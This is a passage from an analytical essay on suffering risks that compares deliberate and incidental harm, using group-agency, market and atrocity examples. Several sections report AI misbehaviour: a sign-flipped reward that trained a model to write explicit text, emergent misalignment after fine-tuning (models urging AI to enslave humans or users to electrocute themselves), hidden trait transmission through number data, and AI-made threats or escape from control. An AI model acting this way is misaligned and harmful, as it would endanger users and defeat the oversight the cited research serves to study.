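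Subordinates may also intend suffering that their leader does not. A ruler who wants only cheap labour may hire guards who enjoy hurting people. The workers' pain is then a side effect for the ruler and an end for the guards.

### Groups with aims that no member shares

Ives's government might count as an agent too. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit and defines an intentional agent by three conditions: it represents how things are, it represents how it would like things to be, and it acts on its surroundings accordingly. Even a thermostat can meet these conditions minimally, while companies, courts and states meet them more fully.

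A group's aims usually resemble those of its members, but they can differ. List's example is a court of three judges deciding a contract case, and the same way of voting could produce a cruel policy. For example, a war council might be permitted to starve a rebellious province only if the province helped the enemy, starving it would frighten other provinces into obeying, and milder measures have failed.

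| | Did the province help the enemy? | Would its hunger frighten the others? | Have milder measures failed? | Should the council starve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The members would unanimously reject the policy of starving the province if they voted on it directly. But if they vote on the three conditions and then apply the rule, the council starves the province to frighten the others. The hunger is then a means for the council, although every member thinks the policy is wrong.

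Some philosophers deny that groups literally want anything. List quotes Anthony Quinton, who held that attributing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to its members. That can't be right about the council, since none of its members supports the plan. List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us at least a provisional reason to think they are agents.

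The council would behave as Bratman says agents with intentions do, even if a sceptic is right that only three people and a rule are involved. Its staff would work out how to cut off the food, turn down plans that would let supplies through, and close any smuggling routes they found. For predicting what happens to the province, it would be more useful to know what the council is trying to achieve than what its members privately prefer.

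Groups can also be at fault for harm that they don't intend. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that recognising the company as an agent could close such gaps in responsibility.

### A market in which nobody aims at the harm

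Not every collection of people is a group agent. List contrasts organised groups with pedestrians who cause a stampede because too many happen to arrive at once. The crowd has no goals and no way of making decisions. A market is more like the crowd than the council, even though many of the companies in it are agents.

Suppose ten companies sell eggs from caged hens at a profit of 5 cents a dozen. Painless housing would cost 8 cents more per dozen. Each company cares enough to accept that cost if it would spare the hens. But a company that switches alone must either raise its price and lose its customers, or lose 3 cents on every dozen. Either way it goes out of business, and the other nine supply its customers with eggs from caged hens.

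The suffering is a side effect for every company, so it is incidental at every level. It doesn't quite fit Baumann's definition, though, because these companies care about the suffering and would pay to prevent it, but none of them can prevent it by paying. The definition should include such cases.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people overlook such cases when they sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's plan. In many situations, changing one agent's behavior would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

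One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

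Many people began to speak of "structural risks" as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective on any risk. If so, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, but it makes no sense to ask what share of all risk is structural. The post still accepts that some risks arise mostly from incentives, without malice or incompetence. For instance, competent companies and governments might gradually hand over control to AI systems because their rivals are doing so.

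A commenter objected that the post too readily called the Uber crash partly an accident, since the engineers must have realised that the car would be less safe. The post's author largely agreed and suggested that most failures come from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives.

The case for a separate category is weaker for s-risks than for AI risks. The word "accident" suggests a malfunction, so it doesn't fit a market that works as usual. "Incidental" doesn't suggest one, and it already covers the egg market. Incentives can also contribute to agential s-risks. If Ives promotes the cruellest governors, replacing Jarvis with another ambitious man will not help the prisoners.

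### Near misses

Writers on s-risks use "near miss" to mean an attempt to give an AI system good values that almost succeeds, but fails in a way that causes terrible harm. The system may then try to cause suffering even though its makers wanted the opposite.

Most goals a system could have are indifferent to suffering, as DiGiovanni points out, so most errors in specifying a goal wouldn't make the system want suffering. But a system meant to reduce suffering has to track it, and a small error might reverse what the system does with that information. The table lists four possible futures, with a welfare score and the number of paperclips for each.

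| Possible future | Welfare | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 5 |
| Machines turn everything into paperclips | 0 | 1,000 |
| Nothing is left | 0 | 0 |
| People live in torment | −100 | 5 |

A system that maximises welfare chooses the future in which people flourish. If a programmer mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the score, the system chooses one in which people are tormented. A system that maximises paperclips is already disastrous, but the same mistake would only make it choose a future with no paperclips, where nobody is left to suffer.

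Suffering is an end for the reversed welfare system under the removal test, since the system assigns the tormented future a value of 100 only because the people in it suffer. But the programmer wanted them to flourish.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls this scenario SignFlip and treats it as a toy example. Engineers could guard against it by having several teams write out the goal independently. The essay also gives a real case in which an almost correct message did more harm than nonsense would have. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked whether a suspicious email was genuine. A colleague meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

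Something similar has happened in training a language model. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a model to continue pieces of text in ways that people rated highly. To keep the text natural, they subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from ordinary language, so that it was maximising

rating − penalty.

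Reversing this whole expression gives −rating + penalty, which rewards bad ratings but also rewards drifting away from ordinary language. That would normally produce gibberish. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, however, and the two reversals cancelled out, leaving

−rating − penalty.

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

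The bug is good evidence that an error can reverse the aim of training without making a system incompetent, but much weaker evidence that the model *intended* to displease anyone. The model may have acquired a habit of writing explicit text without learning how people would rate it. The training also had nothing to do with suffering.

In some near misses, the AI system does not aim to cause suffering. In MisconfiguredMinds, another scenario from Reducing Suffering, people ask an AI system to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures it makes have severe depression or anxiety. The essay calls their suffering incidental. DiGiovanni, by contrast, classes as an agential s-risk the case where an AI system with a flawed conception of happiness deliberately creates as many suffering minds as it can.

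The suffering can be agential or incidental, depending on the system's goal. If the system aims to create happy creatures but has built them badly, removing their misery would serve its goal. If it aims to make as many copies as possible of a certain brain state, and that state is agony, removing the misery would destroy what it values. The second case raises the closeness problem again, because the system intends the brain state but may not think of it as agony.

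### Harmful goals from ordinary training

A system could also acquire a harmful goal when its training works as designed. DiGiovanni suggests that some training methods might systematically favour a preference for harming others, much as evolution favoured such preferences in some humans. For example, if two programs start with 10 points each and one gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3, it ends with 9 points and its rival with 7. A trainer who keeps the programs with the most points overall would discourage this, since 9 is less than 10, but one who keeps the winner of each pair would encourage it.

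The trainer may want only a program that plays well. The program might learn to harm rivals as a means of winning, or become spiteful and want to frustrate them as an end in itself. Both kinds of program would behave the same way during training, but they would behave differently if winning no longer required harming anyone. AI systems might also learn vengefulness by imitating human writing, and DiGiovanni cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example.

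More recent evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Other answers quoted in later work told users to electrocute themselves or recommended violence as a quick way to make money.

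The apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models didn't show the effect when the insecure code was for teaching. Harmful tendencies can also spread through data that looks innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences and trained another model on them. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the second model could still become misaligned.

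*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training early.

These experiments show that developers can unintentionally produce a model that expresses a wish to harm people. Whether the model has such a wish is a separate question. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the popular idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning examples. The less similar the question, the less evil the answer tended to be (average ρ = −0.73). Rewriting the examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice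 into code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

If a model wanted to hurt people in every situation, its behavior should not depend so much on the form of the question. But Li and colleagues' results don't rule out a goal of hurting people only in some situations, since people can also be cruel in some settings and kind in others.

A model's overall rate of bad answers is weak evidence of what it is trying to do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models after fine-tuning on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Some had nearly the same overall rate but a very different mix of behaviours. The kinds measured include hostility to humans, but also flattery and making things up, and a model can do either of those last two without wishing anyone harm.

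To find out whether a model intends harm, researchers would have to vary whether its harmful answers can hurt anyone. If it gives dangerous medical advice, they could make clear to the model that a doctor will correct the advice before anyone follows it. A model that aimed to injure someone would then have less reason to give the advice, while one that had merely learned to write bad answers would probably still give it.

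### Three rules for mixed cases

One way to classify an event with several agents is to go by the intention of the agent closest to the harm. Another is to go by the intention of the agent with the most control over it. A third is to record each agent's intention separately.

| Case | Closest agent | Agent with most control | Each level separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ives's camps, if Jarvis needs only low ration figures | Incidental | Agential | Agential for Ives, incidental for Jarvis and Kemp |
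| The egg market | Incidental | No clear answer | Incidental for every company |
| A near miss like SignFlip | Agential | Incidental before release, agential afterwards | Incidental for the makers, agential for the system |

Classifying a risk by the closest agent's intention is simple, and it fits DiGiovanni's decision to list near misses under agential s-risks. But under this rule, Ives could turn an agential s-risk into an incidental one just by putting indifferent officials between himself and his victims. The rule also takes only the last step into account, which is the fault Zwetsloot and Dafoe find in the labels "accident" and "misuse".

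Counting the intention of whoever has the most control works better for Ives, but it gives no answer for the egg market, where no company has much control. In a near miss, the answer changes over time. The makers have the most control until they release the system, because they can still correct the sign or decide not to run it. If the system then becomes too powerful to stop, it has the most control.

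Whether humans control an AI is also a separate question from whether anyone intends the suffering it causes. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, sort the ways AI could cause suffering partly by whether humans control it. Their category of human misuse includes both governments that use AI for repression and punishment and companies that use it to make factory farming more efficient. Their category of uncontrolled, misaligned AI includes both suffering as a side effect and suffering inflicted to make people obey.

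Recording each level separately works best, because the agents in a mixed case would react differently to the same offer to end the suffering. The makers of a reversed welfare system would give up almost anything to end it, whereas the system would give something up to keep it going. A separate record can also show how much the makers are at fault, which could range from recklessness to no fault at all.

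The drawback is that mixed cases can no longer be counted simply as agential or incidental. Suppose a researcher lists ten equally likely s-risks that would cause equal suffering. Three are agential at every level, five are incidental at every level, and two are near misses like SignFlip. The agential share of expected suffering is 50 percent judged by the systems' goals and 30 percent judged by their makers' goals.

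## Which kind could cause more suffering

Counting s-risks by type, as the researcher did, is a good guide to expected suffering only if they are all equally likely and equally bad. Real ones would differ in both respects. One way to compare them is to estimate

expected suffering = probability × resources × intensity × duration.

Resources are the matter, energy or computing power used to keep the victims in existence. Intensity is how much suffering each unit of resources produces in a year, and duration is how many years the suffering lasts.

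Suppose, for illustration, that an incidental catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and an agential one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The agential one would then cause more expected suffering only if it were over 100 times worse. The two may also differ in size and length, so the required difference in intensity could be larger or smaller than 100 times. For example, an industry that serves a whole civilisation might use 20 percent of the civilisation's resources, while a cruel regime might control only 1 percent. The table shows one way the two catastrophes could cause equal expected suffering.

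| | Incidental | Agential |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Share of resources | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Intensity | 1 | 200 |
| Duration, in thousands of years | 1 | 10 |
| Expected suffering | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The intensity row is the hardest to fill in. Nobody has a scale for comparing an hour of torture with an hour in a cramped cage, and choosing one is partly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks that no amount of discomfort adds up to agony will give agony an enormous weight, which would make agential risks count for more if torture is mostly deliberate.

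### Why deliberate harm might be worse

People who want suffering have a reason to look for ways to cause more of it. The sadistic jailer kept adding pain after it had stopped helping him get a signature. With advanced technology, someone like him might design minds that can suffer more than any evolved animal can. When suffering is a side effect, nobody is trying to increase it, so it would be a coincidence if a mind built for some other job suffered as much as it could.

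This argument is strongest for agents who want suffering as an end, and for those who make threats, since they gain by threatening something worse. It is weaker for the indifferent jailer, who stops when more pain won't get him anything. Indifferent agents also don't try to avoid causing agony. An indifferent owner would run a trillion simulated workers in agony if that were the cheapest way to run them. Deliberate harm is probably more intense on average, but not necessarily by a factor of 200.

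Deliberate harm may also be harder to stop, because a sadist, unlike the egg farmer Ford, would object even to a painless method that cost nothing. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics would be especially hard to correct, because many reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and gets hold of a superintelligent AI in 2040. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs. Althaus and colleagues think most sadists and psychopaths who aren't fanatics are more self-centred, and so easier to buy off.

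History gives this some support. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, while foreign armies overthrew the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A future regime could use AI to watch for revolts, and if its ruler never aged, its opponents could not wait for the ruler to die of old age.

But cruel regimes also make enemies. Althaus and colleagues themselves expect fanatics to lose in the long run, because they reject evidence, quarrel with possible allies and drive away talented people. Incidental suffering rarely provokes this kind of opposition. No country has gone to war to close another's chicken farms, for example, and the people who could stop such suffering often buy the products that cause it.

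Threats are a separate reason for concern. In 2020 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then the parent organisation of the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the view that one of the largest sources of expected suffering could be strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people using AI. Someone who cares about all suffering can be extorted without a hostage, because an extorter can threaten to create new victims. If more people came to care about suffering, incidental suffering should fall, but these threats would become more effective.

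On the other hand, both sides lose when a threatener carries out a threat, so capable agents have good reason to look for arrangements such as surrogate goals. The Foundation's view was a judgement about how future bargaining might go, and no one has data on that.

### Will technology remove only the harms nobody wants?

The most ambitious argument for focusing on agential s-risks is that a civilisation with far better technology would have much more control over what happens, so its future would depend less on nature and accident and more on what powerful agents want. Althaus and colleagues point out that deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people learned how to prevent them. They accept that natural and accidental harms are still the larger problem today, but they think intentional harm will plausibly overtake them, and that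 agential s-risks plausibly dominate the expected disvalue of the future.

If they are right, the effect on duration alone could determine which kind causes more suffering. Suppose an incidental catastrophe lasts 1,000 years before someone finds a cheap, painless substitute, while a deliberate one lasts 100,000 years. With equal resources and intensity, the deliberate one is 100 times worse, which exactly offsets its lower probability of 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100.

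However, the argument doesn't cover every kind of agential s-risk. In a footnote, Althaus and colleagues describe agential s-risks as those "where harm itself is the goal", which is the narrow reading of intent. The middle reading also includes cruelty used as a tool, which technology can make unnecessary. For example, a planter with a cotton-picking machine doesn't need to whip people to make them pick cotton. Threats are an exception, since a threat usually has to involve harm to frighten anyone. Althaus and colleagues count threats as a main source of agential s-risks, although a threatener may not want the harm for its own sake.

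The argument also assumes that people will use the painless methods that technology offers. Disease and starvation killed voters, taxpayers and their children, so people with power had strong reasons to fight them. They didn't have the same reasons to protect chickens, which can't vote or pay taxes. Antibiotics and ventilated sheds made it practical to crowd chickens together, and factory farming grew alongside the technology that was saving human lives. A decline in human deaths is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to victims whom nobody with power cares about.

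Defenders of the argument can answer that factory farming may be temporary. If growing meat without animals becomes cheaper than raising chickens, even Ford will switch. But technology may also keep making the painful method cheaper, and new industries that cause suffering can appear while old ones reform. If each lasts 1,000 years and another then replaces it, incidental suffering could continue indefinitely.

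Wild animals raise a similar difficulty. They have suffered for hundreds of millions of years without anyone wanting them to, and on a far larger scale than the victims of any human atrocity. One can again reply that nobody has yet had the means to help most of them, and that many nature lovers might accept a forest with less pain in it, though some would still want it left alone.

### The ten worst atrocities since 1800

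Althaus and colleagues also listed the ten worst atrocities since 1800 that involved intentional mass killing, and judged that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them. They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. The eight include the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, as well as the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China whose rebel leader claimed to be a messiah. Of the other two, they attribute the Congo Free State mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

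Althaus and colleagues found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the ten deadliest killed 181 million of them. When they sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by motive, they attributed 69 percent of those deaths to fanatical actors and 16 percent to non-fanatical ones.

They describe many of these choices as debatable, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars, leaving seven fanatical entries out of ten. The main finding would hold with that adjustment, or if the Second World War were counted as one entry.

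A bigger question is which deaths count as intentional.

| Event | Treatment in the study | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet famine in Ukraine | Included | Evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse |
| Taiping Rebellion and Dungan Revolt (another war in nineteenth-century China) | Included, with deaths from hunger and disease | Records are too poor to separate them; perhaps half the deaths were from direct violence |
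| Congo Free State | Included, with deaths from hunger and disease | Poor records, and many of these deaths were foreseeable |
| Mao's Great Leap Forward, about 30 million deaths | Excluded | The famine seems to have been an unintended result of bad agricultural theories |
| Famines in British India, 25–30 million deaths | Excluded | Colonial policy worsened droughts but wasn't designed to starve people |

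Each of these decisions is reasonable, but they don't follow a single rule. Historians still dispute whether Stalin meant to starve Ukraine, and most of the deaths in the Congo may have been incidental. The two excluded entries come to between 55 and 60 million deaths, more than a fifth of the study's total for all 116 events.

Adding them might even strengthen the finding about fanaticism, because Mao's government was fanatical when it launched the Great Leap Forward. But it would weaken the link between fanaticism and deliberate harm, since a fanatical regime can unintentionally starve millions of people by acting on theories it believes.

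Althaus and colleagues leave out ordinary disease, hunger and accidents because we can learn little from them about what people want for its own sake. If they had counted all deaths, old age and infections would have filled the list. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to learn what drives people to kill. But a list of only intentional killings can't show that intentional harm is, or will be, greater than the other kinds.

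Neglect also reveals something about people's values. An official who could have relieved a famine but decided it would cost too much has shown a limit on what he would pay to prevent suffering. If people remain willing to pay only a little, that will affect any being whose welfare costs money. Althaus and colleagues also leave out farmed animals, partly for practical reasons, although they call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time.

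Deaths are an imperfect measure of suffering. The study's example is North Korea, where the regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades but has made life miserable for most of the country's 26 million inhabitants.

Intentional killing also does not show that the killers wanted suffering, or even death, as an end. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, analysed data from 1800 to 2020 and found that all three sources of identity were associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. This partly supports the finding about fanaticism. But in Eswaran's model, the basic motive is to acquire territory, and hostility towards another group adds to that motive. An army that kills or drives out people to settle their land may not care whether they suffer.

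A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* made a similar objection, arguing that the Mongols built their empire through conquest and didn't need to think their enemies evil. On this view, the main factor is that one side is much stronger than the other, and ideology often accompanies conquest without causing it. A co-author of the essay replied that a pure conqueror would have no reason to inflict extreme suffering forever and would be open to compromise. That is a good reply to the question of who might create such suffering on purpose, but it doesn't address the suffering of people whom a conqueror keeps alive and working because it is profitable.

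### Few want suffering, but many tolerate it

One argument for worrying more about incidental s-risks is that they require less. An agential s-risk requires someone powerful who intends to cause suffering, while an incidental one requires only people who want something else and don't care enough about the harm to others. Such people are common.

Althaus and colleagues estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, could count as ideological fanatics. They call this estimate highly uncertain and base it largely on surveys about support for political and religious violence, many of them more than ten years old. Supporting violence is also much less extreme than wanting astronomical suffering, though their survey on eternal punishment suggests that some people say they want even that. Fanatics currently have little power. The three states that Althaus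 and colleagues consider clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output, while countries that allow factory farming produce most of the remaining output.

Althaus and colleagues note that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they controlled only 1 percent of the accessible universe. They also worry that advanced AI could let one person do what used to take a state. Past fanatics often took power by coup or revolution, so their numbers may be a poor guide to their chances of taking power. These points make an agential catastrophe more plausible, but they don't make it as likely as one that requires only indifference.

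Artificial minds could greatly increase incidental suffering. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a future in which people wrongly dismiss billions or even trillions of sentient AI systems as mere machines. If the methods that improved their performance also happened to hurt them, their suffering could exceed all the suffering humans have ever inflicted. Some people might also run distressing simulations for purposes as trivial as marketing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) adds that people could eventually use more AI systems than animals, and could increase the number of AI systems faster.

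If AI systems can suffer, though, the same technology would also let a sadist create victims as cheaply as a company creates workers. The company could afford to create more, because its workers earn money that it can spend on new ones, while the sadist has to pay for his victims out of other income.

Leighton and Veldran think that even a well-behaved AI might not prevent all this. Besides misuse and misaligned AI, they describe a third category, in which an AI escapes human control but still follows human values that give suffering too little weight. It might expand factory farming, spread wild animals to new places or pursue goals that leave out suffering. It might also copy human lives that contain severe, chronic pain, because people today accept such lives as normal. Leighton and Veldran worry most that it would make these attitudes permanent.

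The fanaticism essay warns that an AI aligned with Stalin would be a disaster. Leighton and Veldran have a related concern, that an AI aligned with ordinary people could be one too. Most of their examples in this category are incidental, but they also mention artificial suffering as a strategy in conflict, which would be agential on the middle reading.

The best reply is that ordinary people care a little about suffering, and a powerful AI could prevent a lot of it at little cost. Grant would pay 10 cents a dozen to spare his hens pain. An AI that kept his values unchanged would switch to painless eggs as soon as the extra cost fell below that. Freezing people's values and beliefs does more damage when they give suffering no weight, as Ford does, or are wrong about who can suffer. Hill would pay 50 cents if she knew that her hens felt pain, but an AI that preserved her present beliefs would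 pay nothing to spare them.

In a post written partly with Niki Dupuis, the Center for Reducing Suffering warns that AI could make animal suffering more widespread, more intense and harder to reverse. If so, the case for agential s-risks may rest on a false assumption that incidental suffering is milder and more temporary.

### How little anyone knows about the probabilities

All these arguments concern what could happen, and there is hardly any evidence about how likely it is. No s-risk has ever come about, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases. Baumann points out in his typology, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, that researchers also lack clear feedback. Someone who misjudges the chance of a galactic slave economy, for example, may never find out.

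History gives a little evidence about how each kind of suffering could arise. People have tortured prisoners for revenge, carried out threats and ignored the pain of animals they ate. But history doesn't show how often any of these would grow to an astronomical scale, or which faces greater obstacles.

Another post by the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the total risk may be considerable even if each scenario is improbable, because there are many ways for things to go wrong. With 50 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is

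1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 percent.

This might favour the incidental class, since almost any large industry could have victims. But the scenarios may not be independent. If most of them depend on whether future people care about artificial minds, either nearly all or almost none of them may happen, and the chance of at least one happening could be much closer to 1 in 1,000.

The best judgement available is that incidental catastrophes are more likely, because they require less. How much more likely is anyone's guess, and the size of the gap matters. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of an agential catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. It is tempting to settle on 1 in 10,000 as a compromise, but expected suffering depends on the average, which is

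(0.001 + 0.00001) / 2 = 0.000505,

or about 1 in 2,000. If the chance of an incidental catastrophe is still 1 in 100, the agential one now has to be only about 20 times worse to matter more, instead of 100. But the researcher may be just as unsure about the incidental one. If its chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, the average is 0.0505, and the agential catastrophe has to be 100 times worse again.

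## How the cause of suffering guides the choice of intervention

People who want to prevent s-risks have to choose what to work on even if they can't tell whether agential or incidental ones will cause more suffering. The cause still matters, because a remedy that ends one kind of suffering may do nothing about another.

Someone will switch to a painless method if their price of avoidance is higher than the extra cost. Grant would pay 10 cents a dozen to spare his hens, but an aviary costs 36 cents a dozen more than cages. Engineers could bring the aviary's extra cost below 10 cents, campaigners could persuade Grant to pay over 36, or smaller changes in both amounts could close the gap. Hill needs only evidence that hens feel pain, while Cole would turn down even a free substitute.

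The table sets five causes of suffering against five remedies.

| Cause | Painless substitute | Moral concern for victims | Knowledge of who can suffer | Keeping dangerous people from power | Preventing conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End (Cole, who hates the garrison) | Fails, because he wants the suffering itself | Rarely moves him, but may move people who could stop him | Can backfire by helping him find victims | Works if others recognise him in time | Helps if war is what made him hate |
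| Means (the jailer who wants a confession) | Works if it gets the confession as cheaply | Works if he comes to mind the pain enough | Little effect, since he already counts on the pain | Helps, unless his successor has the same incentives | Helps if he wants the confession for a war |
| Executed threat (Evans, who burned the crops) | Works if he accepts a surrogate goal | Restrains him if he feels it, but gives him leverage if only his target does | Can give him new kinds of hostage | Helps, though ordinary bargainers make threats too | Works, because a bargain leaves no threat to carry out |
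| Tolerated side effect (Ford and Grant) | Works if it costs less than they would pay | Works by raising what they would pay | No effect on Ford; some on Grant if he has been looking away | Mostly fails, because ordinary people tolerate the harm | Helps if rivalry makes painless methods unaffordable |
| Unknown side effect (Hill) | Works only by luck, since nobody is looking for one | Does little until she knows there is a victim | Works, because she cares | Fails, because she means no harm | Gives people more time to investigate |

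Research on which beings can suffer has opposite effects on Hill and Cole. If a scientist proved that a certain type of artificial mind feels pain, companies would know to avoid building it, but Cole would know to build it.

Ford might keep using cages even if a substitute were free, because he doesn't mind either way and a small nuisance such as retraining his staff would be enough to stop him from switching. A law or a slightly cheaper painless method would get him to switch even if he still didn't care about the suffering.

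### Keeping cruel people from power

The most developed proposal for dealing with people who want others to suffer is to stop them from becoming powerful. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people with very high levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. They cite Albert Speer's recollection that Hitler loved the film of his would-be assassins being hanged and had it shown repeatedly. A ruler like that with advanced AI and no rivals could cause far more suffering.

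Althaus and Baumann concede that ideology or political chaos may explain atrocities better than the leader's personality does, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. But they point out that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, used it comparatively well, which suggests that personality makes some difference.

They mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat. A clever sadist can lie on a questionnaire. Former colleagues may know more, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at another person's pain, but researchers would probably develop the scans by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who avoid diagnosis. Existing tests can also give weight to the wrong traits. A standard checklist for psychopathy counts impulsiveness,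 yet a callous person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one.

Four years later, *What is malevolence?* reported that nobody had produced a test that intelligent people couldn't manipulate. It also cited a meta-analysis of studies in Western countries, which estimated that about 4.5 percent of adults have psychopathy, or 1.2 percent using the stricter checklist. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, almost 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. As with the survey on eternal punishment, people's agreement with a dramatic statement doesn't mean they would act on it.

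Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people want to run for high office and 20 of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag

0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67 people.

Only 18 of the 67 candidates flagged by the test (27 percent) would be dangerous, and the two dangerous candidates it missed might be the best liars. The 49 harmless candidates it flagged would have good reason to complain. But the country could still find someone suitable among the other 933, so such a test might be acceptable for a few very powerful jobs but not for ordinary ones. Althaus and Baumann make a similar comparison with top-secret security clearances, which involve intrusions that few people would accept for routine work.

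A government could also misuse the test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against extreme dark traits if parents start selecting for other traits anyway. This idea is even more open to misuse. They warn that a regime might label rebelliousness "antisocial" and breed it out. A dictator would be better placed than anyone to run such a programme, so the programme could easily strengthen the people it was supposed to keep out of power.

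A personality test would also miss some people who want others to suffer. *What is malevolence?* notes that people can support retribution for purely ideological reasons, without having an especially cruel personality. A gentle judge who sincerely believes that heretics deserve endless pain might pass every test. Sincere ideals don't prove that someone is safe either, since Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he had any power.

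Limits on everyone's power don't depend on knowing anyone's motives. Althaus and Baumann recommend stable democracy and checks and balances, though many people already work on these. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds measures for AI, such as protecting AI models from theft, keeping the most advanced chips from fanatical regimes, and training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. These would work against a sadist, a fanatic or a cold-blooded opportunist. However, export controls on chips may increase tension between great powers, and war is one way fanatics come to power.

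### Could talking about sadism spread it?

Buhler warns that this whole line of work could backfire. It is very unlikely that anyone would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, so research on the possibility might give the idea to more people than it dissuades. He also thinks that a campaign against sadism could go too far if it reduced spite as well. An agent that will accept a loss to thwart a bully is harder to bully, and people or AI systems without any such willingness could be easy to exploit.

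Publicity might also have the opposite effect. Buhler allows that it could persuade people that sadism is horrible and help those with sadistic tendencies overcome them. *What is malevolence?* gives this some support, noting that some people dislike their own dark traits and find it easier to behave better when others treat them with respect. Less stigma would also make it easier to suspect a colleague of such traits without condemning him.

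*ASI Already Knows About Torture* defends open discussion of s-risks more generally. It argues that threats of this kind wouldn't work on most people, and that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need human help to think of them. A commenter found merit in these arguments but still recommended roughly the current level of caution.

The defence is more convincing for superintelligent AI than for human dictators, who might well take an idea from a vivid essay. But researchers can design a personality test or a constitutional safeguard without describing new forms of torture, and they can avoid much of the risk by choosing carefully which parts of their work to publicise.

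### Moral concern and its side effects

Keeping sadists out of office wouldn't prevent harm that people merely tolerate, such as the harm to Ford's hens. The obvious remedy for such harm is to persuade people to care about more kinds of beings, which advocates call expanding the moral circle. DiGiovanni expects this to reduce incidental and natural s-risks and some agential ones, but describes several ways it could backfire.

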